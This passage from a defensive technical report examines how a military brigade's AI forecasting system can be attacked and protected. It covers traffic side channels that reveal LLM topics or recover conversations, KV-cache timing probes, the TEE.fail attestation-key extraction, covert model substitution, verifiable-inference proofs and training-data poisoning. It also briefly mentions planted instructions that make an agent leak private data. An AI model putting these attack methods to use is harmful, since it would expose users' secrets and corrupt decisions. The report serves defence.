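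The study also covered teams of AI agents working on a shared task, such as fixing software or analysing a contract. Accuracy in picking the right task from ten was up to 90.7% according to the abstract, but 85% to 86% in the detailed results. With traffic from only one agent in the team, accuracy was still 67% to 78%, depending on how the agents were organised. When Pouryousef and colleagues removed all information about message sizes, they could still identify the task from the rhythm of the work 54% to 59% of the time. A brigade that padded every message to the same size could therefore still reveal that its agents were planning a move rather than ordering spare parts.

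All these figures come from a closed test, in which the classifier knew the full list of possible answers and had seen examples of each. A real eavesdropper would also encounter models and tasks that are not on the list. The models ran on the researchers' own server, despite the word "cloud" in the paper's full title, and most were far smaller than today's leading ones. The researchers also assumed that the eavesdropper could tell where each conversation began and ended, which is difficult when many people share a network link.

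Small changes to the system also reduced accuracy. A classifier scored 83% when it was trained and tested on agents organised in the same way, but 52% when the organisation differed. Rewording the prompts cut the accuracy of identifying the model from 93% to 70%. An enemy who trains on a guess about the brigade's system should therefore expect worse results than the published ones.

### Recovering whole conversations

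*NETECHO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that tries to recover the text of both the question and the answer. The attacker first holds thousands of conversations with the victim's application, as an ordinary customer could, and stores each one with its traffic pattern. When the attacker observes a victim's encrypted conversation, software finds the stored conversations with the most similar patterns. A language model then writes a likely answer, using only words that fit the observed lengths, and another model guesses the question. The attacker submits the guessed question to the application, compares the new traffic with the victim's, and repeats the process up to three times.

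The method recovered, on average, about 70% of the information in each conversation. For 1,200 conversations, it required about $55 in fees and 150 hours of processing on graphics chips.

Zhang and colleagues counted a recovery as successful if it was at least 50% similar to the original, a generous standard that about 95% of attempts met. By that measure, "Crossing likely at B" would be a successful recovery of "Crossing likely at A", since 19 of the 20 characters match. The medical questions also followed a template, and the stored questions that the software retrieved were already 94% similar in meaning to the victim's before recovery began. The final guesses were 94% to 96% similar. Recovery helped more with legal texts, raising similarity from 47% to between 54% and 58%.

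Military reports follow templates too, so a brigade cannot assume its text would be harder to recover. But the attacker must first have used the same application, which an outsider normally cannot do on a classified network. A captured tablet would provide that access until an administrator revoked it. If the brigade runs a publicly available model, the enemy could also practise the attack on its own copy, though that copy would lack the brigade's documents and settings.

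### What the defences achieve

The first three rows of the table below give McDonald and Bar Or's results for GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model that was unusually hard to protect. The score is again the area under the precision-recall curve. The figure for constant-rate links comes from *ditto* (Meier, Lenders and Vanbever, 2022), which describes a traffic-hiding system for large private networks.

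| Defence | Measured benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Padding: random extra text in each message | Score fell from 97.5% to 92.9% | More bytes in every message |
| Batching: five tokens per message | Score fell from 98.2% to 94.8% | Text appears in small jumps |
| Dummy packets at random times | Score fell from 98.1% to 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |
| Constant-rate link | Visible traffic is independent of real traffic by design | Only about 70% of a fast link is usable without a significant slowdown |
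| Complete answers only | Removes the sequence of sizes and gaps; no score available | The user waits for the whole answer |
| Running the model locally | Removes the network traffic; no score available | Needs computers near the user, where the enemy may capture them |

Even a drop of four or five points can ruin the attack when the watched topic is rare. In the main experiment, the two models that scored between 91% and 94% had a projected precision of only 2.3% at 10% recall. At the headquarters, that would mean about 43 false alarms for every correct detection. The comparison is rough because the scores come from separate tests, but McDonald and Bar Or also judge that padding probably makes the current attack impractical.

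Batching worked better on most other models, and groups of five tokens removed most of the risk. But it is not reliable everywhere. Alibaba's Qwen models already averaged 4.4 tokens per message and still scored about 99%.

How well padding works depends on what else the traffic reveals. Zhang and colleagues used both message lengths and the grouping of tokens to identify the correct one of ten medical topics 94% of the time on DeepSeek's service and 73% of the time on GPT-4o's. Padding hides the lengths, leaving only the grouping, and accuracy falls to 73% for DeepSeek and 11% for GPT-4o, which is close to guessing. Adding up to 20% dummy packets reduced accuracy by only about two points on average, and in most of their tests a large reduction required 50% or 100%.

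Padding also has to cover the last link to the user. Zhang and colleagues found that many chat programs receive padded or batched text from the model's provider, then forward it to the user one token at a time without padding. A brigade that buys a protected model and adds its own chat program could undo the protection without noticing.

Sending only complete answers is especially useful on a low-bandwidth radio link. A 300-token answer has about 1,360 characters. If the radio encrypts every token separately, it adds 28 bytes per token, or 8,400 bytes in total, and the answer takes about 8.1 seconds to send at 9,600 bits per second. Encrypted as one block, the answer takes about 1.2 seconds. The brigade could pad every answer to 2,400 bytes so that all have the same length, and each would still take only two seconds.

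The user has to wait for the model to finish. In tests by Pouryousef and colleagues, a typical gap between pieces of an answer was 19 to 52 milliseconds, so 300 pieces would take between 6 and 16 seconds. That is acceptable for a forecast that stays valid for an hour. The waiting time can also reveal the answer's length, since longer answers take longer to write. McDonald and Bar Or cite earlier work that used total response time to infer which language a model was translating into. Releasing every answer exactly 20 seconds after the question would hide these differences in response time, as long as the model always finishes by then.

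### Links that never change their rhythm

A constant-rate link sends packets of the same size at regular intervals, even when there is no data to send. The sender then fills the packets with padding and encrypts them, so an eavesdropper cannot tell them from packets that carry data. *RFC 9347* (Hopps, 2023), an internet standard, describes how to do this efficiently. The sender can pack several short messages into one packet or split a long message across several, so it needs padding only when it runs out of data.

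On the brigade's 9,600-bit link, packets of 300 bytes would leave four times a second. A forecast with its ML-DSA-87 signature would need 17 packets and take 4.25 seconds, compared with 4.13 seconds on an ordinary link, ignoring packet headers. The added delay is small because the hidden traffic has the whole channel to itself. If the brigade reserved only half the channel for it, the same forecast would take 8.5 seconds. Other units could not use the reserved half even when the brigade had nothing to send.

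Hopps allows a constant rate only where the user controls the entire path, since a sender that ignores congestion can harm everyone else on a shared network. A second mode slows down when the network is busy. An observer can see its rate, but the rate depends on congestion, not on what the brigade is sending.

*ditto* uses a repeating pattern of several sizes, which requires less padding. With a pattern of 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 1,500 bytes, for example, an 800-byte packet waits for the next 1,000-byte place and gets 200 bytes of padding. Meier and colleagues ran the system on network switches, so users' computers needed no changes. Most links between permanent headquarters have enough spare capacity to carry the extra traffic.

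Results from the Tor anonymity network are less encouraging. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) reports that Tamaraw, a strong defence for Tor, added 78% to delays and 135% to bandwidth. The paper argues that designers should reduce leakage as far as a fixed limit on overhead allows, such as 10% extra bandwidth, rather than try to eliminate it. That is reasonable for routine questions to a chatbot. For the few links that carry level 3 secrets, a brigade may prefer to send traffic at a constant rate, because this also works against attacks that nobody has thought of yet. *SkillWatermark*, for example, describes planted instructions that make an AI agent's traffic encode private information. Sending traffic on a fixed schedule, regardless of the agent's activity, would remove such a signal, while random padding might leave it readable.

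Running the model on a computer at the headquarters avoids the network, but information can still leak. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) reconstructs a local model's output from traces in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory. Such an attack needs access to the computer itself, as do the physical attacks on servers in the next section.

### Timing leaks between users of one server

An attacker can exploit some timing leaks with just an account on the same server, without eavesdropping. A language model processes the entire question before it starts to answer. Many servers keep the intermediate results in memory, in a KV cache, and reuse them when another question begins with the same words, so the second answer starts sooner.

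Suppose a brigade officer's prompt begins "The reserve will move to bridge A". A partner's liaison officer with an account on the same server submits that sentence, then one that ends in "bridge B", and measures how long each reply takes to start. If the reply to the bridge A sentence starts noticeably sooner, someone has probably already typed that sentence. Access checks on documents would not prevent this, because the replies need not contain anything secret.

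*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) tested three attacks of this kind. One recovered a hidden word or part of a word from 467 candidates in 92.4% of cases on a model with 14 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training), but in only 6.2% of cases on a model with 1.8 billion. Larger models leak more because reusing their earlier computations saves more time.

Their defence, Mirage, relies on the attacker having to try many guesses after the same opening words. It counts the different continuations that users try after a sensitive opening. Once the count passes a limit, Mirage delays the whole answer as if the server had started from scratch, while the processor carries on with other work. This cut the success rate of all three attacks to 0.4% or less. On a model with 8 billion parameters, the first word still arrived in about 150 milliseconds for an ordinary user, and in 418 milliseconds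 during an attack.

A simpler defence gives each user a separate cache. This reduced attack success rates to 1% or less, but the 14-billion-parameter model took 44% to 46% longer to produce its first word. When Yan and Zhang ran the 8-billion-parameter model at full capacity, Mirage handled about 1.6 times as many requests as separate caches did.

For a brigade, separate caches are probably the better choice. Adding 45% to 150 milliseconds means a delay of less than a tenth of a second, which nobody planning a river defence would notice. Mirage has to detect which openings are sensitive, and it lets the first guess through at full speed. The brigade can keep some of the savings by sharing a cache among people with identical access rights. Mirage makes more sense for a large national server that runs close to capacity.

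### From commercial clouds to military networks

The results for commercial systems apply most directly to staff who use a chat program over an ordinary encrypted network, where each token travels in its own packet. In that case, an eavesdropper can measure the same things whether the server is military or commercial.

Military encryptors may hide much of this information, depending on how they work. A link encryptor that sends everything on a line as one continuous stream of bits leaves no visible packet boundaries, so an eavesdropper cannot measure token sizes or separate one officer's questions from another's. An encryptor for internet traffic hides the original addresses, but packet sizes and timing remain visible if it encrypts each packet separately and adds no padding. None of the experiments above included a military encryptor, so a brigade should record its own encrypted traffic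 and run the published attacks on it.

Padding at the encryptor is of limited value unless it is extensive, and extensive padding may cause delays and lost packets, according to *All encrypted networks security or window dressing* from BCS, the British professional body for computing. For satellites, The Aerospace Corporation's *Traffic Flow Analysis Defense* recommends disguising the volume, duration and regularity of transmissions where the value of the link and the attacker's skill justify it.

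Short forecasts in a fixed format can reveal their content through their length. If one message uses the word "likely" and another uses "possible", the second is two bytes longer, and encryption preserves the difference. Replacing each word with a one-byte code removes it. Sending forecasts at fixed times, which helps hide their sources, also keeps an eavesdropper from noticing when a forecast changes.

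### Finding a headquarters by its radio

Encryption does not hide the fact that a radio is transmitting, or where it is. Two enemy receivers at different places can each measure the direction of the signal, and lines drawn in those directions cross at the transmitter. With an error of one degree at a distance of 20 kilometres, each line is off by about 350 metres. That may be too imprecise for aiming a single shell, but it is precise enough to direct a drone's search.

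The amount of traffic is also a clue. BCS's *The All-Encrypted Network and the Cyber Threat* (2019) lists what an observer might learn from packet sizes, timing and direction, including who is communicating, where they are and how soon they will act. Suppose a headquarters normally makes about 20 transmissions an hour but makes 60 an hour one night. Random variation would almost never cause that jump, so an enemy could infer that something was about to happen without identifying any question put to the AI.

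Running an AI model on a distant server can give an enemy more radio traffic to detect. Every question and streamed answer adds transmissions, and staff ask the most questions when they are planning something. With a local model, they only need to transmit the finished forecast. For a headquarters within range of enemy receivers, reducing transmissions is a stronger reason to use a local model than preventing any of the attacks on streamed text.

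A constant-rate radio link would hide the surge in activity, but it would also transmit all night, giving the enemy hours to locate the transmitter. Constant rates therefore suit cables and fixed sites better than a headquarters that is trying to hide. Such a headquarters can use cable where possible, put its antenna some distance away, aim the signal in a narrow beam and transmit at the lowest power that works.

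A transmitter can also send short bursts on a fixed schedule. A five-second burst carries 6,000 bytes, enough for a signed forecast and some padding. With one burst every half hour, the transmitter is on the air 0.3% of the time, and the enemy sees the same pattern whether or not the forecast has changed. A new forecast waits an average of 15 minutes to be sent. A burst every five minutes cuts the average wait to two and a half minutes but gives the enemy six times as many chances to measure the signal's direction.

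Missile warnings cannot wait for the next scheduled burst, but sending them off schedule reveals little to the enemy. Sending an urgent change to the crossing forecast off schedule is riskier, because a burst at 0400 could reveal that the brigade has worked out the enemy's plan. If the reserve can still reach the other bridge in time after the next scheduled burst, the headquarters should wait.

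## Securing the computer and proving which model produced the prediction

Encryption and signatures protect the 0200 forecast only after the model has written it. While the model is working, the drone images, the intercepted call and the 70% figure are unencrypted in the computer's memory, where an intruder who controls the machine can read them. The intruder can also swap the two bridges in the forecast before the computer signs it, and every battalion would then receive a false forecast with a valid signature. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) points out that servers can't do anything useful with encrypted data unless they use techniques that require much more computation, such as homomorphic encryption.

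### From power-on to the signed forecast

When the computer starts, a small program fixed in its chip checks the signature on the firmware. The firmware then checks the operating system, which checks the forecasting software, and each stage starts the next only if the signature is valid. An old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so the computer also needs a stored minimum version number that can only increase.

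A security chip can record what started. It holds a value R, which begins at zero, and the computer updates it before each stage runs:

R_new = Hash(R_old ‖ Hash(next stage))

Software cannot set R directly. Malware that loads at any stage changes R and has no practical way to restore the approved value. The chip can therefore release the disk key only if R has the approved value.

The model file needs its own check. Before loading it, the software computes its SHA-384 hash and compares the hash with a list signed by whoever approved the model. A model with 30 billion parameters, at two bytes each, fills 60 gigabytes, which takes two minutes to hash at 500 megabytes per second. The list must also cover the model's standing instructions, settings and output template, because someone who swaps "bridge A" and "bridge B" in the template reverses every forecast without changing the model. The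 check runs only at loading, so an intruder with administrator rights could still alter the model in memory afterwards.

The brigade's signing key belongs in a hardware security module, a separate device that makes signatures but never reveals the key. An intruder cannot copy the key and forge forecasts from elsewhere, but could still use the module to sign a false one. If the module counts its signatures, the brigade can discover this later. For example, if the module has made 1,051 signatures but the log contains only 1,048 forecasts, three signatures need an explanation.

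Disk encryption protects stored forecasts and source reports while the computer is switched off. While it is running, the disk key is in memory, and anyone who has taken control of the computer can access the files. Common disk encryption also lacks a tag like the one on a radio message to detect changes, so a thief could replace parts of the disk with older encrypted copies and return it without the change being noticed. The model's input records therefore need signatures too.

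Tamper response protects the data if someone opens the case. When sensors detect a broken seal, light or an abnormal voltage, the device erases its keys. Overwriting a two-terabyte disk at 500 megabytes per second takes more than an hour, whereas erasing the 32-byte key that decrypts it is almost instant. The sensors need a battery to work when the power is off. A hard jolt during a battle could also set them off and erase the keys, so a brigade should keep a sealed spare set at a safer headquarters.

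### Trusted execution environments and attestation

The measures so far do little against a disloyal administrator or malware with an administrator's rights. A trusted execution environment is a hardware-protected area of a processor meant to keep data and code safe even from the machine's operator. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP encrypt the memory of a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one, with keys that the host's operating system never holds. Large models run mostly on graphics chips, and NVIDIA's recent ones extend this protection to the work they do. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), data is also encrypted as it travels between the processor and the graphics chips, and from one graphics chip to another.

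Attestation lets a headquarters check such a machine before trusting it with secrets:

1. The headquarters sends the machine a random number.
2. The processor returns a signed statement containing that number and a hash of the software it loaded. The graphics chip returns a statement of its own.
3. The headquarters traces the signatures back to the chipmakers' root keys and compares the hashes with its approved list.
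4. If everything matches, it sends the key that decrypts the model and the brigade's reports.

Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs have described a similar design, in which a server must prove it is trustworthy before it can read users' data. Attestation covers the software at launch, so if an intruder later exploits a bug in the approved software, the hash does not change.

The slowdown depends more on the software than on the chip:

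| Hardware and task | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| One B200, adapted software | Under 1% |
| Four B200s, 229-billion-parameter model | About 1.5% |
| Eight B200s, same model | About 3% |
| One B200, unmodified software | 35–39% |
| Eight B200s, training a model | 10–13% |
| One H100, 7-billion-parameter model | 15% |
| One H100, 30-billion-parameter model | 17% |

The B200 figures are from Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field. They traced the large losses to the commands the processor sends to the graphics chip, which each take about 12 microseconds longer over the encrypted channel. In their test program, one step of writing an answer required about 181 commands and took 2.4 times as long with protection on. When they bundled the commands into one, the step took only 1.04 times as long.

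The H100 figures come from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026). The paper gives the losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the protected speed, not the ordinary one. The wait for the first token rose by 22% for the smaller model and 28% for the larger. The test ran with signature checks at start-up switched off, so a machine in "confidential" mode may still lack other protections.

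A brigade that makes 300 predictions a day could probably accept even the worst of these losses. Neither paper tested the protection against an attacker.

### TEE.fail

In October 2025, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, showed that trusted execution environments do not hold up against someone with physical access to the computer. The researchers used under $1,000 in second-hand parts to build an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and the computer's main board and records the data passing between them. Earlier work had put the price of such equipment at about $170,000.

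The interposer reads only encrypted data, but Intel and AMD use deterministic encryption, which always turns the same value at the same address into the same encrypted text. The attacker can therefore tell when a value repeats. When a processor makes a signature, it looks up table entries that depend on a few bits of a secret number. Chuang and colleagues recovered those bits by recognising the entries, and eventually recovered the attestation key of a fully updated Intel machine.

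With that key, the researchers could sign a statement that any computer was genuine and protected. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran unprotected AI software that still passed the checks. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, one forged statement contained nonsensical software hashes and still earned Intel's highest trust rating. The Hacker News reports that the researchers said they could read a user's data and return incorrect output while faking a successful attestation. An attacker who did this to the brigade's computer could steal its forecast and give it a false one. The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

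Two related attacks on older DDR4 memory, WireTap and Battering RAM, had appeared weeks earlier. Like TEE.fail, WireTap reads encrypted memory passively, while Battering RAM redirects memory addresses so an attacker can also write to memory. Intel recommends a stronger memory mode against Battering RAM on its newer server processors. No microcode update (a change to a processor's internal instructions) can fix the deterministic encryption that TEE.fail exploits, so affected machines will stay vulnerable as long as they are in service.

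AMD and Intel both replied that they do not promise to stop physical attacks of this kind, and AMD plans no fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 as affected. In a separate statement, Intel (2025) says that its memory encryption gives limited secrecy and no protection against alteration or replay by someone with physical access. Schneier objects that such environments are supposed to protect against physical access. Chuang and colleagues blame the way people use these environments. The makers designed the server versions for data centres with a trustworthy operator, but many customers buy them to avoid having to trust the operator.

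### A guarded data centre and a captured vehicle

The makers' position is reasonable for a guarded military data centre, where an attacker has to open a server and control its operating system. Locked racks, seals and a rule that technicians work in pairs make this difficult, but these measures could still fail if a technician is corrupt or a server was altered before delivery.

The headquarters should accept only individual processors that it knows are in its own buildings, as Chuang and colleagues also suggest. If it accepts every genuine processor, guarding the building is not enough. The enemy can buy the same model of processor, extract its key in a laboratory and use the key to make any computer look genuine. The headquarters would then send its secrets to the enemy's machine. If the headquarters accepts only its own processors, the enemy would need the key from one of them. Intel says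 that owners can identify the platforms they control by their certificates.

A vehicle near the front fails the same test. Its processor is on the approved list, and after a capture the enemy can work on it with no guards to stop them. Estimates of how long the attack takes range from three minutes, in a report that Schneier quotes, to 15 minutes, in the Ethereum forum post. In the earlier example, a battalion took 25 minutes to report a captured radio missing. An enemy team that already had the equipment might extract a vehicle's key in that time, before the brigade could revoke the key. But getting the interposer to the vehicle and taking over its operating system would probably take longer than the attack itself.

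In a vehicle, a trusted execution environment helps protect against malicious software, but the brigade should plan as if it offers no protection after capture. Tamper response and keeping few secrets on board give more protection in that case. The vehicle's computer can store the current forecast without its sources, fetch other documents only when a task needs them, and erase its keys if nobody enters a code every few hours. If the crew can switch the computer off before abandoning it, the enemy gets an encrypted disk instead of a running computer.

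### When the supplier changes the model

A secure computer can still run a different model from the one the brigade tested if the supplier has changed it. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites research by Gao and colleagues, who found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama, a family of openly available models from Meta, gave answers statistically incompatible with the original weights. Compression to save money and faulty software can both cause this mismatch, so it does not establish a motive.

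*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists changes that would save a supplier money without being obvious in any one answer. The supplier could use a smaller model at busy times, use coarser number formats, skip layers, shorten the input, allow less time for reasoning, or reuse a stored answer to an earlier, similar question. Each could affect the bridge forecast. Shortening the input, for example, might remove the patrol's report of engine noise.

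If the brigade holds the model file, it can detect any change, even to a single parameter, by checking the file's hash. Suppose the supplier installs an update at 2300 that makes the model slightly more cautious. At the next start, the hash no longer matches the signed list, and the software does not load the file. If someone bypasses that check, the 0200 forecast carries an unapproved model identifier, and the battalions reject the forecast.

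The brigade also needs a signed version record to find out what changed. Each entry can contain hashes of the model, instructions and settings, the approving official's name, the date, and the hash of the previous entry. Deleting or rewriting an old entry would then leave hashes that don't match. With this record, investigators could identify in minutes which of last month's forecasts came from a faulty version.

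US rules also address interference by suppliers, but a brigade that uses a model over a network never sees the model file. It therefore cannot check any hash that comes with the answer and has to trust the supplier.

Regular test questions can help reveal whether a model has been replaced or altered. *One Token Is Enough* proposes identifying a model by how often it gives each one-token answer to a trivial question. If an approved model picks 7 in 60% of cases when asked for a random digit, it should do so about 120 times in 200. A result of 90 would be more than four standard deviations away, so the model or its settings would almost certainly have changed. However, a dishonest supplier could recognise the test questions and send only those to the approved model, and the test can't show which model wrote a particular forecast.

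### Logs and repeat runs

The easiest evidence to produce about a particular forecast is a signed log of the question, the model's hash, the settings and the answer. It is good evidence if the signature comes from hardware the brigade controls. A log signed by the supplier is much weaker because, as Song puts it, the signer is the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

A brigade that holds the model's weights can run the forecast again on a second computer and compare the results. The results may differ slightly even if nobody has tampered with the forecast, because computers round numbers and different chips add them in different orders. With three significant digits, (1,000 − 1,000) + 0.4 gives 0.4, but 1,000 + (−1,000 + 0.4) gives 0 because −999.6 rounds to −1,000. The differences are usually tiny, but if "likely" and "possible" are almost equally probable as the next word,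 rounding can change which one the model picks and alter everything that follows.

*DiFR* (2025) gives both runs the same random seed, which makes them nearly identical, and tolerates the small differences that remain. *TAO* (2025) instead checks each operation's result and accepts it if it is within an error limit for that operation. A changed model produces larger or more frequent differences than rounding can cause.

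Many of these methods check only a random sample of predictions, which can catch a supplier who substitutes a cheaper model to save money but is nearly useless against a single well-chosen falsification. If a supplier has replaced the model for a fraction f of the predictions, n checks catch at least one with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n. If the substitute answers one question in ten, ten checks have a 65% chance of catching it. But if an enemy has altered only tonight's bridge forecast, ten checks among the day's 300 predictions have a 3% chance of including it.

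For level 3 predictions, the brigade can repeat every run on a second computer before anyone acts. This doubles the computing for those predictions, but any cryptographic proof would require far more. The second computer should have a different administrator and get its model file and source data by a different route. Otherwise both machines may produce the same false answer.

### Statistical audits of a supplier

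A customer without the model's weights can ask the supplier to prove part of the computation. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), an auditor sends questions like any other user and demands proof only after the answers arrive, so the supplier cannot treat those questions differently. The supplier then proves the value of a statistic that measures how far the answer departs from what the claimed model would give. Rounding makes each result imprecise, but over many questions the values from an honest supplier differ from those of a cheating one.

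*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses a hash tree over all the values the model computed. The supplier commits to the tree, then reveals a few values along a path through the model. For Llama-2-7B, committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12.4 milliseconds, with a proof of about 3.4 megabytes. Making a full proof for the same model with an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds. The lighter proof is much faster because it examines only a small part of the computation, but this means it can miss a small alteration.

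Song's own system also checks a sample of the computation and lets the supplier run its normal software. Its default settings would let a supplier replace just under half of the words in every answer and still pass. That is adequate for catching a supplier that substitutes a cheaper model, but not for protecting a prediction in which changing one letter is enough to send the reserve to the wrong bridge.

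### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can cover the whole computation without revealing the weights. The supplier first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights. With each answer it then proves the statement

y = F(W, x, r)

where y is the answer, F the model's computation, W the committed weights, x the question and r the random seed.

Checking a model's work is faster than repeating it. Much of that work is multiplying large tables of numbers. To check whether A × B = C for tables with 8,000 rows and columns, the checker picks a random list of numbers v and tests whether A × (B × v) = C × v. This takes 192 million multiplications (3 × 8,000²), whereas recomputing A × B takes 512 billion (8,000³). If the arithmetic is modulo a prime near 2 billion, a wrong C has at most about a one in 2 billion chance of passing. Proof systems apply related checks to the whole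 model. They derive the random numbers from a hash of what the supplier has already committed to, so the supplier cannot choose numbers that hide an error.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve in November, a system meant to detect whether someone has secretly substituted another model or tampered with the answer as it left the server. Anthropic's team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. On one H100 chip, it proves about 110 tokens per second, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. Before FlashProve, the only existing proof for Maverick took 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026) in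 *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. Proving still uses 72 to 94 times as much graphics-chip time as running the model normally.

By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the one the model rates most likely to come next. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which presents a competing system, describes this as a limitation. It may matter less for a forecast in a fixed format, because one token can state the choice between A and B. But the percentage and the time would not be covered unless the brigade requested proofs for those tokens too.

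Sable proves every token of an answer. For Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32.5 billion parameters, proving 4,096 tokens on one graphics chip took 92.5 seconds, roughly 50 times as long as computing them, and cost about 6.4 cents. A 16,384-token sequence took 398 seconds and cost 28 cents. Sable does not hide the weights completely, and Solberg estimates that a private model would leak after about 20,000 proofs. At 300 predictions a day, a brigade would reach that number in 67 days. This limit does not apply to openly available models, because their weights are already public.

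Both systems produce proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, which avoids the rounding differences between chips. That version does not always agree with the original. In Solberg's tests on Wikipedia text, the most likely next token matched in 86.3% of positions, although the whole-number versions of two newer models scored less than two percentage points below the originals on standard exams. The brigade should therefore test and approve the whole-number version, because the proof does not cover the original.

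The programs need checking as well. Pogorelec reports that FlashProve's designers proved the security of its protocol in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, but do not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match. The main advantage of proofs generated by systems like FlashProve over attestation is that they do not rely on a secret inside a chip, so an enemy who extracts a processor's key gains nothing.

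### Computing on encrypted data

All these methods help show that an answer is genuine, but the computer can still read the data. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate on numbers it cannot read. A toy version hides 3 and 5 by adding secret numbers to them, say 40 and 70. The server receives 43 and 75 and returns their sum, 118. The owner subtracts 110, the sum of the secret numbers, and gets 8. Real schemes also support multiplication and use much stronger mathematics.

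A language model needs many operations that these schemes cannot perform directly, such as division, so engineers replace them with approximations built from addition and multiplication. Fan, Chen and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model this way in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (2026). One pass over a 128-token input, perhaps 100 words, took 366 seconds on an H100, down from 1,652 seconds with an earlier design. A 20-token forecast would take about two hours if every token needed a pass that long. *TurboFHE* (2026) spreads the work over several graphics chips to shorten the wait.

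Homomorphic encryption does not protect integrity. Fan and colleagues assume that the server follows instructions and only tries to read the data. A hostile server could run a different model, and the headquarters would decrypt the false forecast without warning. The brigade would therefore need a separate proof of the computation. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a protocol that combines privacy and verification. It lets a user run a 70-billion-parameter model with 179 megabytes of local storage instead of 140 gigabytes. Protocols that split the secret among several servers are another option, but they exchange more data during the computation than a battlefield radio could carry.

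### Which methods work in the field

The times below come from tests with different hardware and input lengths, so they are useful for judging rough scale but not for ranking the systems. The GPT-2 results, from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), are the closest to what a rugged computer without a graphics chip could do.

| Method | Model size (parameters) | Hardware | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
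| Full proof | 0.1 to 0.8 billion (GPT-2) | 32 processor threads | 104 to 526 s for 16 tokens | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| Full proof | 13 billion | One A100 | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | Solberg |
| Full proof, weights not hidden | 32.5 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | Solberg |
| Proof of one token per request | 400 billion, about 17 billion active | One H100 | 223 s for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | Solberg |
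| Homomorphic encryption | 8 billion | One H100 | 366 s for a 128-token input | Fan and colleagues |

A vehicle can use verified start-up, signed model files, hardware keys, encrypted storage and tamper response, all of which need little computing power. It should not try to prove which model produced a prediction, because doing so for just a few words takes minutes on a processor even with GPT-2, a 2019 model that is far too weak for this work.

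A brigade headquarters can add a second computer and repeat its level 3 forecasts on it. If it has a suitable graphics chip, it could also prove a forecast in a few minutes, which is fast enough for a crossing expected in three hours but far too slow for a missile warning. The proof would be too large to send to the battalions. At 9,600 bits per second, sending a FlashProve proof would take more than four hours, and sending Sable's 135-mebibyte proof would take almost 33 hours. The headquarters would have to check the proof itself and send the battalions a signed statement of the result.

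Large data centres are best suited to trusted execution environments, with a list of approved processors, and to proofs from a supplier that keeps its model weights secret. Proving 300 predictions a day at 6.4 cents each would cost about $19, so delay and immature software are bigger obstacles than money. Homomorphic encryption is still too slow for urgent forecasts from a language model, but it may suit a small calculation on an ally's secret data if the answer can wait overnight.

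## Catching a false prediction that passes every cryptographic check

Suppose that at 0130 the enemy tows six wooden copies of bridging vehicles along the road to bridge A. The drone films them, the approved model identifies them as real vehicles, and at 0200 the system forecasts a 70% chance of a crossing at A. The brigade's computer signs the forecast and every battalion accepts the signature, but the enemy crosses at B. The signature proves only that the brigade's system issued the forecast. A proof of which model ran would also have passed, because the approved model ran.

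The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with two other US agencies and with agencies from Australia, Britain and New Zealand, makes the same point about signed records of where a picture came from and who edited it. These records help a reader judge whether the picture is authentic, but they cannot show that what it depicts is true.

An enemy who cannot break the cryptography or get into the computer can still falsify a prediction by corrupting the data or deceiving the sensors. They can also hide instructions in documents that a language model reads, or take over the screen where the commander reads the result.

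### Data as a military target

In *The Data Is the Target*, Bresnick and Probasco argue that AI analysis of large amounts of data makes data corruption a possible military strategy, with serious consequences for civilians who also rely on data. An enemy who can influence what an army's systems read can cause false predictions without access to the army's keys, networks or models.

The victim may also see no sign of the attack. INSS (2026), an Israeli security research institute, points out that poisoned data, unlike propaganda, can affect people who never see it, because they see only the output of a tool that has already absorbed it.

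Poisoning training data can be cheap. Some public training sets are lists of links to pictures on other people's websites. If a site's owner lets the web address lapse, anyone can buy it and replace the pictures. According to the NSA, an attacker can often gain enough control of a dataset to poison it this way for about $1,000, and in some cases for $60. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages twice a month at known times, so an attacker can insert false edits just before a copy is made, leaving editors no time to remove them. One analysis estimated that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. Storing a hash of each item when it joins the dataset exposes later changes, but an item that was false from the start passes the hash check.

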